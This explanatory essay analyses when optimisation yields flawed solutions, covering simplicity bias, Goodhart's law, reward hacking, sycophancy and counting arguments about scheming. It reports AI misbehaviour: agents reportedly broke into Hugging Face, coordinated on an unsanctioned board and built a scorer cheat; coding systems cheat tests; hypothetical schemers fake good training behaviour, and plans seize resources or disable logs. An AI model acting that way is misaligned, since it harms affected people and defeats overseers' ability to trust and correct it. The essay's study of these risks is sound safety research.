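The property rules out *stable* algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the problem changes a little. For example, an algorithm might look for the largest group of people who all know one another in a club where each pair of members is equally likely to know each other or not. If we randomly redraw the acquaintances one pair at a time until every pair has been redrawn, a stable algorithm's answer can change only slightly at each step. But a large group in the original club shares few members with any large group in the final one, so the answer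 has to change a lot overall. If every large group in all of these clubs shares either most of its members with the original answer or very few, an algorithm that always found a large group would have to switch from one kind to the other in a single step. A stable algorithm can't do that, so at least one of the groups it finds along the way must be too small.

In a club of N members, the largest such group has about 2 log₂ N members when N is large, and a simple algorithm finds one about half that size. Richard Karp asked in 1976 for an efficient algorithm that does substantially better, and nobody has found one. Proofs that compare pairs of solutions show that stable algorithms can't find groups larger than about 1.71 log₂ N. For a closely related problem, proofs that compare many solutions at once show that stable algorithms can't do noticeably better than half the optimum.

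Isolation alone doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as the perceptron shows. Gamarnik separates weak clustering, which applies to all but a tiny fraction of solutions, from strong clustering, which applies to all of them. Under weak clustering, an algorithm can still find one of the exceptions. An overlap gap leaves no exceptions, and the symmetric perceptron has an overlap gap when the number of patterns is close enough to the limit. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) similarly describes clustering as a hypothetical explanation of hardness and the overlap gap as a provable barrier. The barrier applies only to certain classes of algorithms, so an algorithm whose answers change abruptly might get past it.

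An overlap gap also helps predict where an approximate optimiser will stop. Gamarnik reports that in some models of magnetic materials with an overlap gap, the best known algorithms stop at the highest score at which the gap is still absent. Stopping there could be good or bad, because the plans with higher scores could be the most harmful ones or the only sound ones.

### Training favours simple functions

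Like perceptrons with weights of ±1, ordinary neural networks favour a small minority of the solutions that fit their training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained small networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits until they classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are 2^100, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images, and the training data rule out none of them. If all were equally likely, the average network would get half of the new images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ would make three errors or fewer.

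In a million training runs, the networks got 1.9% of the new images wrong on average, and a few tens of labellings of those images accounted for 90% of the results. Mingard and colleagues compared this with drawing a network's weights at random and keeping the network only if it fits all the training images. They approximated the results of this second procedure mathematically, since almost no random network would pass. Its error rate was 1.6%, and the same few labellings made up most of the results. The match also held for other kinds of network, and for clothing images, film reviews and radar data.

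Training therefore favours good labellings mostly because of how weights determine a network's behaviour, and less because of the path training takes. Far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and on these tasks the simple functions were usually the accurate ones. The bad share predicts the outcome of training quite well here, provided the base distribution is over random weights rather than over equally likely functions.

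This evidence comes from small networks, yes-or-no tasks and test sets of 50 or 100 examples. The match was not exact, and details such as the training algorithm and batch size changed the probabilities slightly. The network's design also had an effect, as adding a standard image-recognition component made the most accurate labelling more likely under both procedures.

### Counting arguments about goals

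A dispute about AI systems' goals depends on the same choice of base distribution. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. In his strict counting argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will do well in training for the sake of that goal. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore score highly, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

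Carlsmith himself relies more on a hazier version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something in training works against it. Judging subjectively rather than by a count, he puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and has learned from human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks.

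Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Practically every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, yet trained networks generalise. Bad solutions are also within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples, and found some that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than guessing on new data. These networks were close to the one that ordinary training produced, which was 98.5% accurate.

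Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting a die's faces gives each a one in six chance, but counting every angle at which the die could come to rest implies that it would usually balance on a corner. Counting goals could make sense if an AI system had a separate slot for a goal and a general-purpose engine for pursuing it. They think such a design is inefficient, and that training instead produces many habits suited to particular situations, which people may later describe as a goal.

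Some critics of the essay agree that the strict argument is weak, because nobody has a good reason to treat all goals as equally likely. Others object to the comparison with overfitting, which was a real problem until researchers developed methods that avoid it. They argue that this later success doesn't show people were wrong to expect the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that current methods prevent scheming.

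The digit experiment supports Belrose and Pope against the strict argument. Training found labellings with at most three errors, although they were outnumbered by about 10²⁵ to one, so a count is little use for predicting the outcome without knowing how strongly training favours each solution. *counting arguments in ai safety* limits its general form of the argument accordingly, to cases where there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

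The evidence is harder to apply to goals, however, because the new digits came from the same source as the training digits. A schemer would behave well in situations like those in training and badly only when it had a real opportunity to gain power, which training may never have offered. Belrose and Pope discuss a frog that snaps at flies and could equally be aiming at small black dots. They consider the difference unimportant, since evolution only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. But developers put AI systems into new situations all the time, and in some of these the difference could matter a great deal.

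It is also unclear whether a preference for simplicity makes schemers more or less likely. Carlsmith considers the possibility that schemers are simpler, because they can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope answer that "simple" is ambiguous, and that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Neither side has directly measured which goals training favours. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists as an open question which training methods and network designs most strongly favour deceptive over helpful behaviour.

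### The geometry of a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of bias, because its path depends on the limits of what a system can do. Suppose a system has 12 minutes to answer questions. A thorough answer takes two minutes and has a true value of 3, while a quick answer takes one minute and has a true value of 1. The proxy counts every answer as 1. Training starts from one answer of each kind and always makes the change that raises the proxy fastest.

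| Stage of training | Thorough answers | Quick answers | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All 12 minutes in use | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

While the system has time left, it can give more answers of both kinds, so the proxy and the true value rise together. Once it has used all 12 minutes, it can raise the proxy only by replacing a thorough answer with two quick ones, and each replacement lowers the true value by one point.

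Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this picture holds more generally. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a high-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are directions in that space. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward, and the risk grows with each new face the policy meets.

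Small changes in the proxy can therefore have large effects. If the proxy in the example counted a thorough answer as 1.9, training would still end with 12 quick answers and a true value of 12. At 2.1, it would end with six thorough answers and a true value of 18, the best possible.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a wrong reward affects the true reward in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that optimising a wrong reward often doesn't cause such a fall.

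The geometry also provides a stopping rule for someone who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below a limit set by that angle. In the example, the angle is just under 27 degrees, and the rule for 27 degrees sets the limit at 0.64. The gain drops from 1.41 to 0.45 when the time runs out, so training stops at the peak. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to protect against every true reward that the angle allows. If the real angle is larger than assumed, the protection may fail.

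### Training that starts from a capable model

Karwowski and colleagues start from a policy that chooses actions at random. Language model developers instead start reinforcement learning from a model already trained on vast amounts of text, so some ways of earning the reward are much more common at the start than others.

In a simple model, training can magnify such a difference. Suppose a coding system solves a task properly in 6% of its attempts, passes by cheating the tests in 3%, and fails in 91%. Every program that passes earns the same reward. A third of passing programs are then cheats, so sampling until a program passes yields a cheat one time in three. The optimum under a KL penalty keeps the same proportion, because it multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor.

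Gradient training without a penalty changes the proportion of cheats among passing programs. Suppose one adjustable number controls the probability of each kind of attempt. Each update then raises the number for a successful kind in proportion to how often that kind occurs, so the more common kind makes up a growing share of the successes. By the time 99% of attempts pass, only about 3% of the passing programs are cheats. If the system had started with 6% cheats and 3% proper solutions, about 97% would be cheats, even with the same task, tests and reward.

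In a real network, the same parameters affect many tasks, so rewarding a cheat on one task can also make cheating more likely on others. Cheats may also pass more reliably than honest attempts, which favours them over a long training run even if they start out rarer. UK AISI notes that as a policy improves, it also changes the data it learns from, and that current theories of training don't yet explain where that process leads. Even training runs with identical designs can end in quite different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise.

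### What makes search bias help or harm

Search bias helps when the features that make a solution easy to reach also tend to make it good. In the perceptron, solutions in large clusters were easier to find and also agreed better with the teacher. A preference for simple functions helps when the task follows a simple rule, and harms when a shortcut is simpler than the real solution. In the base-conversion exercise, the loop with no case for zero is shorter than the correct program and passes the original five tests, so a search biased towards short programs would return the faulty loop. Once the suite includes x = 0, that loop fails, and the same bias favours a correct program over a list of memorised answers, because only the list grows with each added test.

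The solution also depends on what a search can do on its way to finding it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that writes many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even if the system wrote a huge number of plans, they expect the result to be odd but passive, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. They think a plan to hack the classifier would not score best, because the classifier has learned to recognise the features of safe and risky medical plans.

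A system that can act and learn from the results can reach other kinds of solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills spent several days breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, apparently to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Unlike the imagined hospital system, which could only choose among finished plans, the agents could investigate the scorer and build on one another's discoveries. They seem to have been after the score and not power at a later date, so this is not evidence of scheming in Carlsmith's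 sense, and it does not show which part of their training led to the behaviour.

Developers can test which way a search is biased by comparing its solutions with others that have the same proxy score, using a measure that played no part in the search. Baldassi and colleagues did this with networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They took a network that the algorithm had found, made small random changes to it one at a time, and kept only the changes that left its training score perfect. The networks produced later in this process did worse on new digits than the original, so the algorithm's bias had helped on this task.

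## When most acceptable solutions are flawed

Most plans involve more choices than anyone checks. Suppose an AI system sets up a company's web server and must pass tests that check whether pages load and customers can log in. The tests don't cover 100 other settings, such as who can read the backups, and a wrong choice for any of them would do real damage. Even if the system gets each of these settings right 99% of the time, most of the set-ups that pass contain at least one fault.

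### Counting unchecked choices

Call a plan bad if at least one of its m unchecked choices is faulty. Suppose each choice is faulty with probability p under the base distribution, independently of the other choices, including those that the tests cover. Passing the tests then gives no information about the unchecked choices. A plan is good only if all m of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)^m, so

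bad share = 1 − (1 − p)^m

For p = 1%, the bad share is 63% with 100 unchecked choices and over 99% with 500. When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−mp), so the bad share depends almost entirely on mp, the average number of faults per plan. Doubling the number of unchecked choices therefore raises the bad share about as much as doubling the fault rate. To keep the bad share below 5% with 500 unchecked choices, the fault rate could be no higher than about one in 10,000 choices.

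### Faults that change the score

A fault that no test checks for can still affect the score. Suppose the server's speed also counts towards the score. Leaving the backups unencrypted saves time and so raises the score, while logging every request in needless detail slows the server down and lowers it. Selecting for high scores therefore makes faults that raise the score more common and faults that lower it rarer.

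Suppose selection multiplies a plan's relative probability by k for each fault it contains. In the weighted total, each choice then contributes 1 − p if it is right and kp if it is faulty. All plans together have weight (1 − p + kp)^m, of which the good plans make up (1 − p)^m. The formula becomes

bad share = 1 − ((1 − p) / (1 − p + kp))^m

The table gives the result for p = 1%.

| Effect of selection on the odds of each fault | 10 unchecked choices | 100 unchecked choices | 500 unchecked choices |
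|---|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 10 (k = 1/10) | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| None (k = 1) | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| Multiplies them by 10 (k = 10) | 62% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Multiplying the odds of each fault by ten has nearly the same effect as having ten times as many unchecked choices. Whether faults raise or lower the score therefore matters as much as the number of unchecked choices. But selecting against faults helps only up to a point. Even when it cuts the odds of each fault to a tenth (k = 1/10), the share of acceptable solutions that are bad reaches 99% at 5,000 unchecked choices.

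The best policy under a KL penalty weights plans by e^(U/λ), so if each fault adds s to the score, k is exactly e^(s/λ). A fault that adds 2.3λ has a k of about 10. With a pass threshold, a constant k is usually only an approximation. For example, if the rest of the score is normally distributed, raising the threshold increases k for a fault that adds the same small amount to the score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Optimising a reward under a KL penalty makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^(U/λ) under the base distribution. A similar rule holds for best-of-n, where the weight depends on a candidate's rank.

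Researchers tested how often reward models favour sycophancy by taking factual questions and adding a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A fault can therefore correlate positively with the score on some questions and negatively on others, even with the same reward model.

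The link can also change sign as selection gets stronger. Suppose half of all answers are correct and score 1. Of the flawed ones, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10. Flawed answers score only 0.1 on average, so weak selection (λ = 3) reduces their share from 50% to 48%. Stronger selection (λ = 1) gives the few that score 10 so much weight that the flawed share rises to 99%. A developer who compared average scores would have expected it to fall.

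Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the formula, this brings k back to 1. With 100 unchecked choices, the bad share would still be 63%, because those faults were there before selection. The penalty also needs a reliable detector for the fault, so developers can't use it against faults they haven't thought of.

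### Competition for shared resources

Faults often raise the score because avoiding them takes time, money or computing power that could have gone into whatever the score measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, this competition for resources eventually makes an incomplete proxy harmful.

In one example, a company that runs a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality. It leaves out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, even though diversity is no harder to measure than engagement quality.

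Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true value of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, true value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at 0.

In the same example, a strict threshold can make every acceptable plan bad. If the company accepts any plan with a proxy score of at least 10, the best plan, with every attribute at 5, is acceptable. If it raises the threshold to 14, the squares of revenue and engagement quality must add up to at least 98. Diversity and well-being then add up to at most 2, and true value is at most 16, so no acceptable plan improves on the starting point, whatever the base distribution.

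Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns a system that keeps raising its proxy towards the highest feasible level. It makes these assumptions:

- True value is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one.
- Every attribute uses up a shared resource, so that at the limit, more of one means less of another.
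- For any level of true value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these assumptions, true value eventually falls below any given level u, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from a feasible state that has the highest proxy score among those with a true value of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees some of the resource, which can go into an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a true value of at least u, so a system that gets close enough to the highest possible score must end up below u.

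The last two assumptions are essential. Suppose a factory divides ten units of effort between output x and maintenance y, and its true value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Maintenance can go below zero if the factory strips its machines for parts. An even split is worth 1.99. If the proxy counts only output and maintenance can't fall below zero, the factory puts all its effort into output and gets a true value of about 1, a loss but not a disaster. If maintenance can fall to −5, the true value is about −146. But if true value were x + y, every split would be worth 10, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving omitted attributes to their minimum may be optimal.

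The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimising and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm disappears if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly. People can also avoid it by repeatedly updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for them to keep up. Many checks don't reward optimisation beyond a pass. Once a program passes all its tests, saving time by skipping a security check doesn't raise its score, and k stays close to 1 unless the program needed that time to pass.

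Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply similar reasoning from economics to current AI systems. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what people really want. Wang and Huang prove that it puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation leaves out, and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable.

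The distortion can be small, even if it is inevitable in this model. Suppose two aspects are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. If the evaluation drives half of the system's behaviour, the uncovered aspect gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, but total quality is only about 5% below the best possible. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on a covered aspect can improve an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

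They expect the problem to grow as developers give AI systems more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If tests cover each tool separately but no pairs, and each interaction goes wrong 1% of the time, then 36% of acceptable plans that use ten tools are bad, and practically all of those that use a hundred are. The share depends on how many tools a plan uses, not how many are available. Plans that use five of the hundred tools have ten pairs each, and 10% of them are bad.

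An evaluator could instead judge the final result as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. This doesn't settle the matter, because true value is also a single number, and a system rewarded with exactly that number would have no reason to neglect anything. The problem is that a score may not depend on the right things, which can happen however many numbers it includes.

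### Concentration of measure

The formula for the bad share also gives the share of a high-dimensional shape's volume that lies near its surface. Shrinking a ball by 1% in every direction leaves 0.99^d of its volume, where d is the number of dimensions, so the outermost 1% contains 63% of the volume in 100 dimensions and over 99% in 500. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) gives a lower bound of 1 − e^(−εd) for the share of volume within a distance ε of the surface of a ball of radius 1. Similarly, if we trim a strip from the range of each coordinate of a cube, a random point from the original cube lies in the remaining inner cube only if every coordinate avoids its strip, just as a plan is good only if every choice is right.

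*Concentration of measure* is a broader property of many high-dimensional spaces. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that any set containing, say, 1% of the probability in such a space is only a short distance from 99% of the points. For example, suppose a plan consists of 10,000 yes-or-no choices, each made by coin toss. The number of "yes" choices then averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the bad plans are the 1% with the most "yes" choices, they have at least about 5,116. Since 99% of all plans have at least 4,884, changing at most about 230 choices (2.3%) turns any of them into a bad one. By a known theorem, no other way of picking the 1% would put it further from the rest.

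Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on a simple task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

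Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by starting from a random point and moving along the sphere in whichever direction made the network do worse. On the smaller sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors using the same search, though they may have missed some.

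They also proved that, for any classifier on this task, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√d. Here d is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% corresponds to z = 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the nearest error is on average only about 0.1 away. Doubling that distance would require reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. The limit holds because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Even if all the errors form a cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator, where most points are.

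Almost every point can therefore have a misclassified point nearby even when only a tiny share of points are misclassified, and a search that moves towards errors can easily reach one. A typical misclassified point also has a correctly classified one nearby.

In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network whose answers depend on 500 coefficients. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. Testing on random points reveals very little about any one coefficient, so each is like an unchecked choice. With 50 million training points, all 500 were within the range. With one million, 325 were outside it, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong values largely cancelled out. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network from a flawless solution and kept training it. Its average loss, the quantity that training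 minimises, kept improving, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

### Limits of the geometric argument

Real data are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its nearest error was 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the data allows errors about five times as far away, so it can't fully explain why the network's errors were so close.

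In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a similar gap on several image benchmarks. In most settings, the best classifiers were far more vulnerable than concentration alone would require. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) cites this work as evidence that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability.

In a theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), the assumption that fails is that a class's images are spread widely over the possible images. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the images of one class are spread evenly over all possible combinations. If a classifier assigns less than half of the combinations to that class, it misclassifies over 99% of the class's images either as they are or after a typical change of 0.01 per pixel. But this guarantee weakens as the class's highest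 density rises. If the class used only half of each pixel's range, that density would be 2^10,000 times as high, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about small changes.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data are concentrated in small parts of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. As the resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the assumptions behind most of the theorems. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolutions, even for networks designed to resist them. Forcing the classifier into a particular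 wrong answer took only a slightly larger change than forcing it into any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

The argument is even less certain for plans than for images. Language models don't write programs by making each choice independently at random, and nobody has shown that their outputs form a concentrated space. So we can't conclude from the number of dimensions alone that most acceptable plans are bad, or even that a bad one is always close.

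### What makes bad solutions common or rare

The table below uses the unchecked-choices formula to compare conditions that affect the bad share. Each row changes one feature of a case with 100 unchecked choices and a fault rate of 1%, where the bad share is 63%.

| Condition | Change to the calculation | Bad share |
|---|---|---|
| The check covers less of the plan | m = 500 | 99.3% |
| The generator is less reliable | p = 5% | 99.4% |
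| Faults free resources that raise the score | k = 10 | 99.99% |
| A fault passes only if the plan also conceals it, which happens one time in ten | k = 1/10 | 10% |
| Faults occur in groups of ten | m = 10 | 10% |
| Only five of the unchecked choices can do harm | m = 5 | 5% |
| A plan fails only if more than 2% of its choices are faulty | Count plans with at least three faults | 8% |

*Costly concealment* protects well when every fault needs its own disguise. If a fault needs three separate disguises, each of which turns up one time in ten, k falls to 1/1,000 and the bad share to 0.1%. But one disguise may hide every fault, as when a program switches off the log that would have revealed them. If one plan in ten has such a disguise, the bad share is 15% with 100 unchecked choices and 94% with 500, compared with 40% for 500 choices that each need a separate disguise. A search can also learn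 to conceal faults. If the system gets feedback on which faults reviewers caught, disguises may become more common, moving k back towards 1.

*Dependent faults* can greatly change the share of plans that are bad. If all 100 choices follow from one assumption that is wrong 1% of the time, the bad share is 1%, and each bad plan has 100 faults. If every plan has exactly one fault, in a random place, each choice still has a 1% fault rate, but the bad share is 100%. One therefore can't estimate the bad share well from the fault rate and the number of choices without also knowing how the faults occur together.

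Faults in unchecked choices may also be correlated with faults that tests catch, in which case passing a test is evidence about the unchecked choices too. Suppose half of all plans come from careful work, with faults in 0.1% of choices, and half from careless work, with faults in 5%. Among all plans, 54% have a fault in their 100 unchecked choices. A test that covers 50 other choices and rejects any plan with a fault in them removes most of the careless plans, and the share with a fault in the unchecked choices falls to 16%. This inference fails if the system learns to be careful only with the choices that are tested.

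*Harmless choices* don't count towards m. A long program contains thousands of decisions about names, layout and the order of independent steps, and most of them can't hurt anyone. Counting them all would greatly exaggerate the bad share. But a choice that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. For example, printing a customer's details in an error message may be harmless if only the program's developers see it, but dangerous if other people do.

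High dimension can even make bad plans rarer if faults do damage only when there are many of them. A survey, for example, can still give an accurate average with a few wrong entries, whereas a single wrong entry in a list of drug doses can kill a patient. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls concentration a "blessing of dimensionality" because it keeps some random fluctuations under control. Suppose a plan fails only if more than 2% of its choices are faulty, as in the last row of the table. With 1,000 unchecked choices instead of 100, the fraction of faulty choices stays closer to its average of 1%, and the share of bad plans falls from 8% to less than 0.2%.

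## Are most plans that achieve an ambitious goal harmful?

A plan can be harmful without containing a mistake. Some writers on AI safety claim that nearly every plan that would achieve a sufficiently ambitious goal is harmful in this way, because the surest ways to achieve it involve taking resources that people need. Others think that a plan picked at random from the plans that people would approve of is probably good, and that the danger comes from searching too hard for the best one. Both groups are making claims about the share of acceptable plans that are bad, but they have different plans and different checks for acceptability in mind.

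### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The more reassuring claim comes from a 2014 thought experiment. People have confined a superintelligent, malevolent AI system so well that it can only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors. Each future comes with honest instructions for bringing it about, and if the inspectors approve, it happens. The system would try to design a *siren world*, a future that the inspectors find irresistible but that conceals enormous suffering. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the system has plenty of room to hide things.

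The argument holds without the malevolent system, because any siren world it could design is already one of the possible futures. A search through all of them would find that world even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

Siren worlds may be rare, because they must contain both the suffering and everything needed to hide it. A search for the most impressive future is more likely to end at a *marketing world*, in which every detail serves to impress the inspectors. Such a world may hide nothing terrible, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be good either. Suppose one world contains happy people who live as they like, and another contains puppets that a hidden operator fully controls. Whatever signs of happiness the inspectors look for, the operator can make the puppets show more of them. Adding checks doesn't solve this, because the search then favours worlds that pass those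 checks too.

If the inspectors instead pick at random among all the futures they would call "pretty good", they are unlikely to get a siren world or a marketing world, since both have to meet very specific requirements. In an example using figures from the discussion that followed, one world in 10^100 is good and passes inspection, while one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The inspectors draw worlds at random and keep the one they rank highest, which is always a deceptive world if they have drawn one.

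| Worlds searched | Good worlds expected | Chance of meeting a deceptive world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 0.1 | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^101 | 10 | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^110 | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^120 | 10^20 | 63% |
| 10^121 | 10^21 | over 99.99% |

A search of 10^110 worlds would find about ten billion good ones and almost certainly no deceptive ones. If the inspectors took the first world that passed, the risk that it was deceptive would be one in 10^20, however long they had to look. If they chose the highest-ranked world instead, the risk would grow with the size of the search, and for 10^110 worlds it would be ten billion times as high.

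The inspectors could also restrict the search to realistic futures. If 25 yes-or-no decisions will shape the future, there are 2^25, or about 33 million, possible combinations. That is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. Because people chose the decisions for their importance, these futures are also much more likely to include a good one than 33 million random futures. But if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI system that tries to impress the inspectors, switching it on would bring back the search that the restriction was meant to avoid.

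Critics asked why the highest-ranked world should be worse than any other that passes inspection, since selection does harm only if making a world more impressive to the inspectors makes it less good. One reply is that real improvements get harder to find as worlds get better, while exploiting an inspector's bias stays about as easy.

A bigger gap in the argument is that even if deception is rare, the share of acceptable plans that are bad can still be high. A world that wasn't designed to impress or deceive can pass inspection and still be terrible in some respect that nobody checked. Under the unchecked-choices formula, nearly all acceptable plans could be bad in this way. Picking at random is safe only if most worlds that pass are good in the unchecked respects, which requires a base distribution that favours good worlds. One critic suspected that "random" here meant "weighted by how plausible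 the world is". Plausible futures tend to be ones that people would work to bring about, so weighting by plausibility already favours what people want.

### A random plan that works

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the opposite claim. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The essay imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve a technological goal far beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. According to MIRI, carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for these reasons:

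1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan usually has to develop knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. These are *convergent instrumental strategies*, steps that help with almost any goal.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources. People are also potential threats, because they might, for instance, build a rival AI system with a different plan.

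The danger on this view comes from the task itself. It doesn't require hostility or self-awareness in whatever produced the plan.

The second reason concerns how much more often one kind of plan succeeds than another. Suppose one plan in 10,000 includes seizing resources and disabling opponents. If these takeover plans succeed a million times as often as the rest, they make up 99% of all successful plans, but if they succeed only a hundred times as often, they make up about 1%. Their advantage is also limited by how often the other plans succeed. If the other plans succeed one time in 1,000, takeover plans can succeed at most 1,000 times as often, so they make up at most about 9% of successful plans. The argument is much stronger for goals that harmless plans almost never achieve.

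The weighting by length matters just as much. If each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) halves a plan's weight, a plan 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely to turn up. One reader asked why lethal plans would be the most common if shorter plans get more weight, since seizing resources adds steps. A possible answer is that restraint takes longer to describe than ruthlessness. "Do this by any means" is short, while a full description of everything people want left alone would be very long. But the comparison also depends on the formal language, since a language could have a single short command for leaving people alone.

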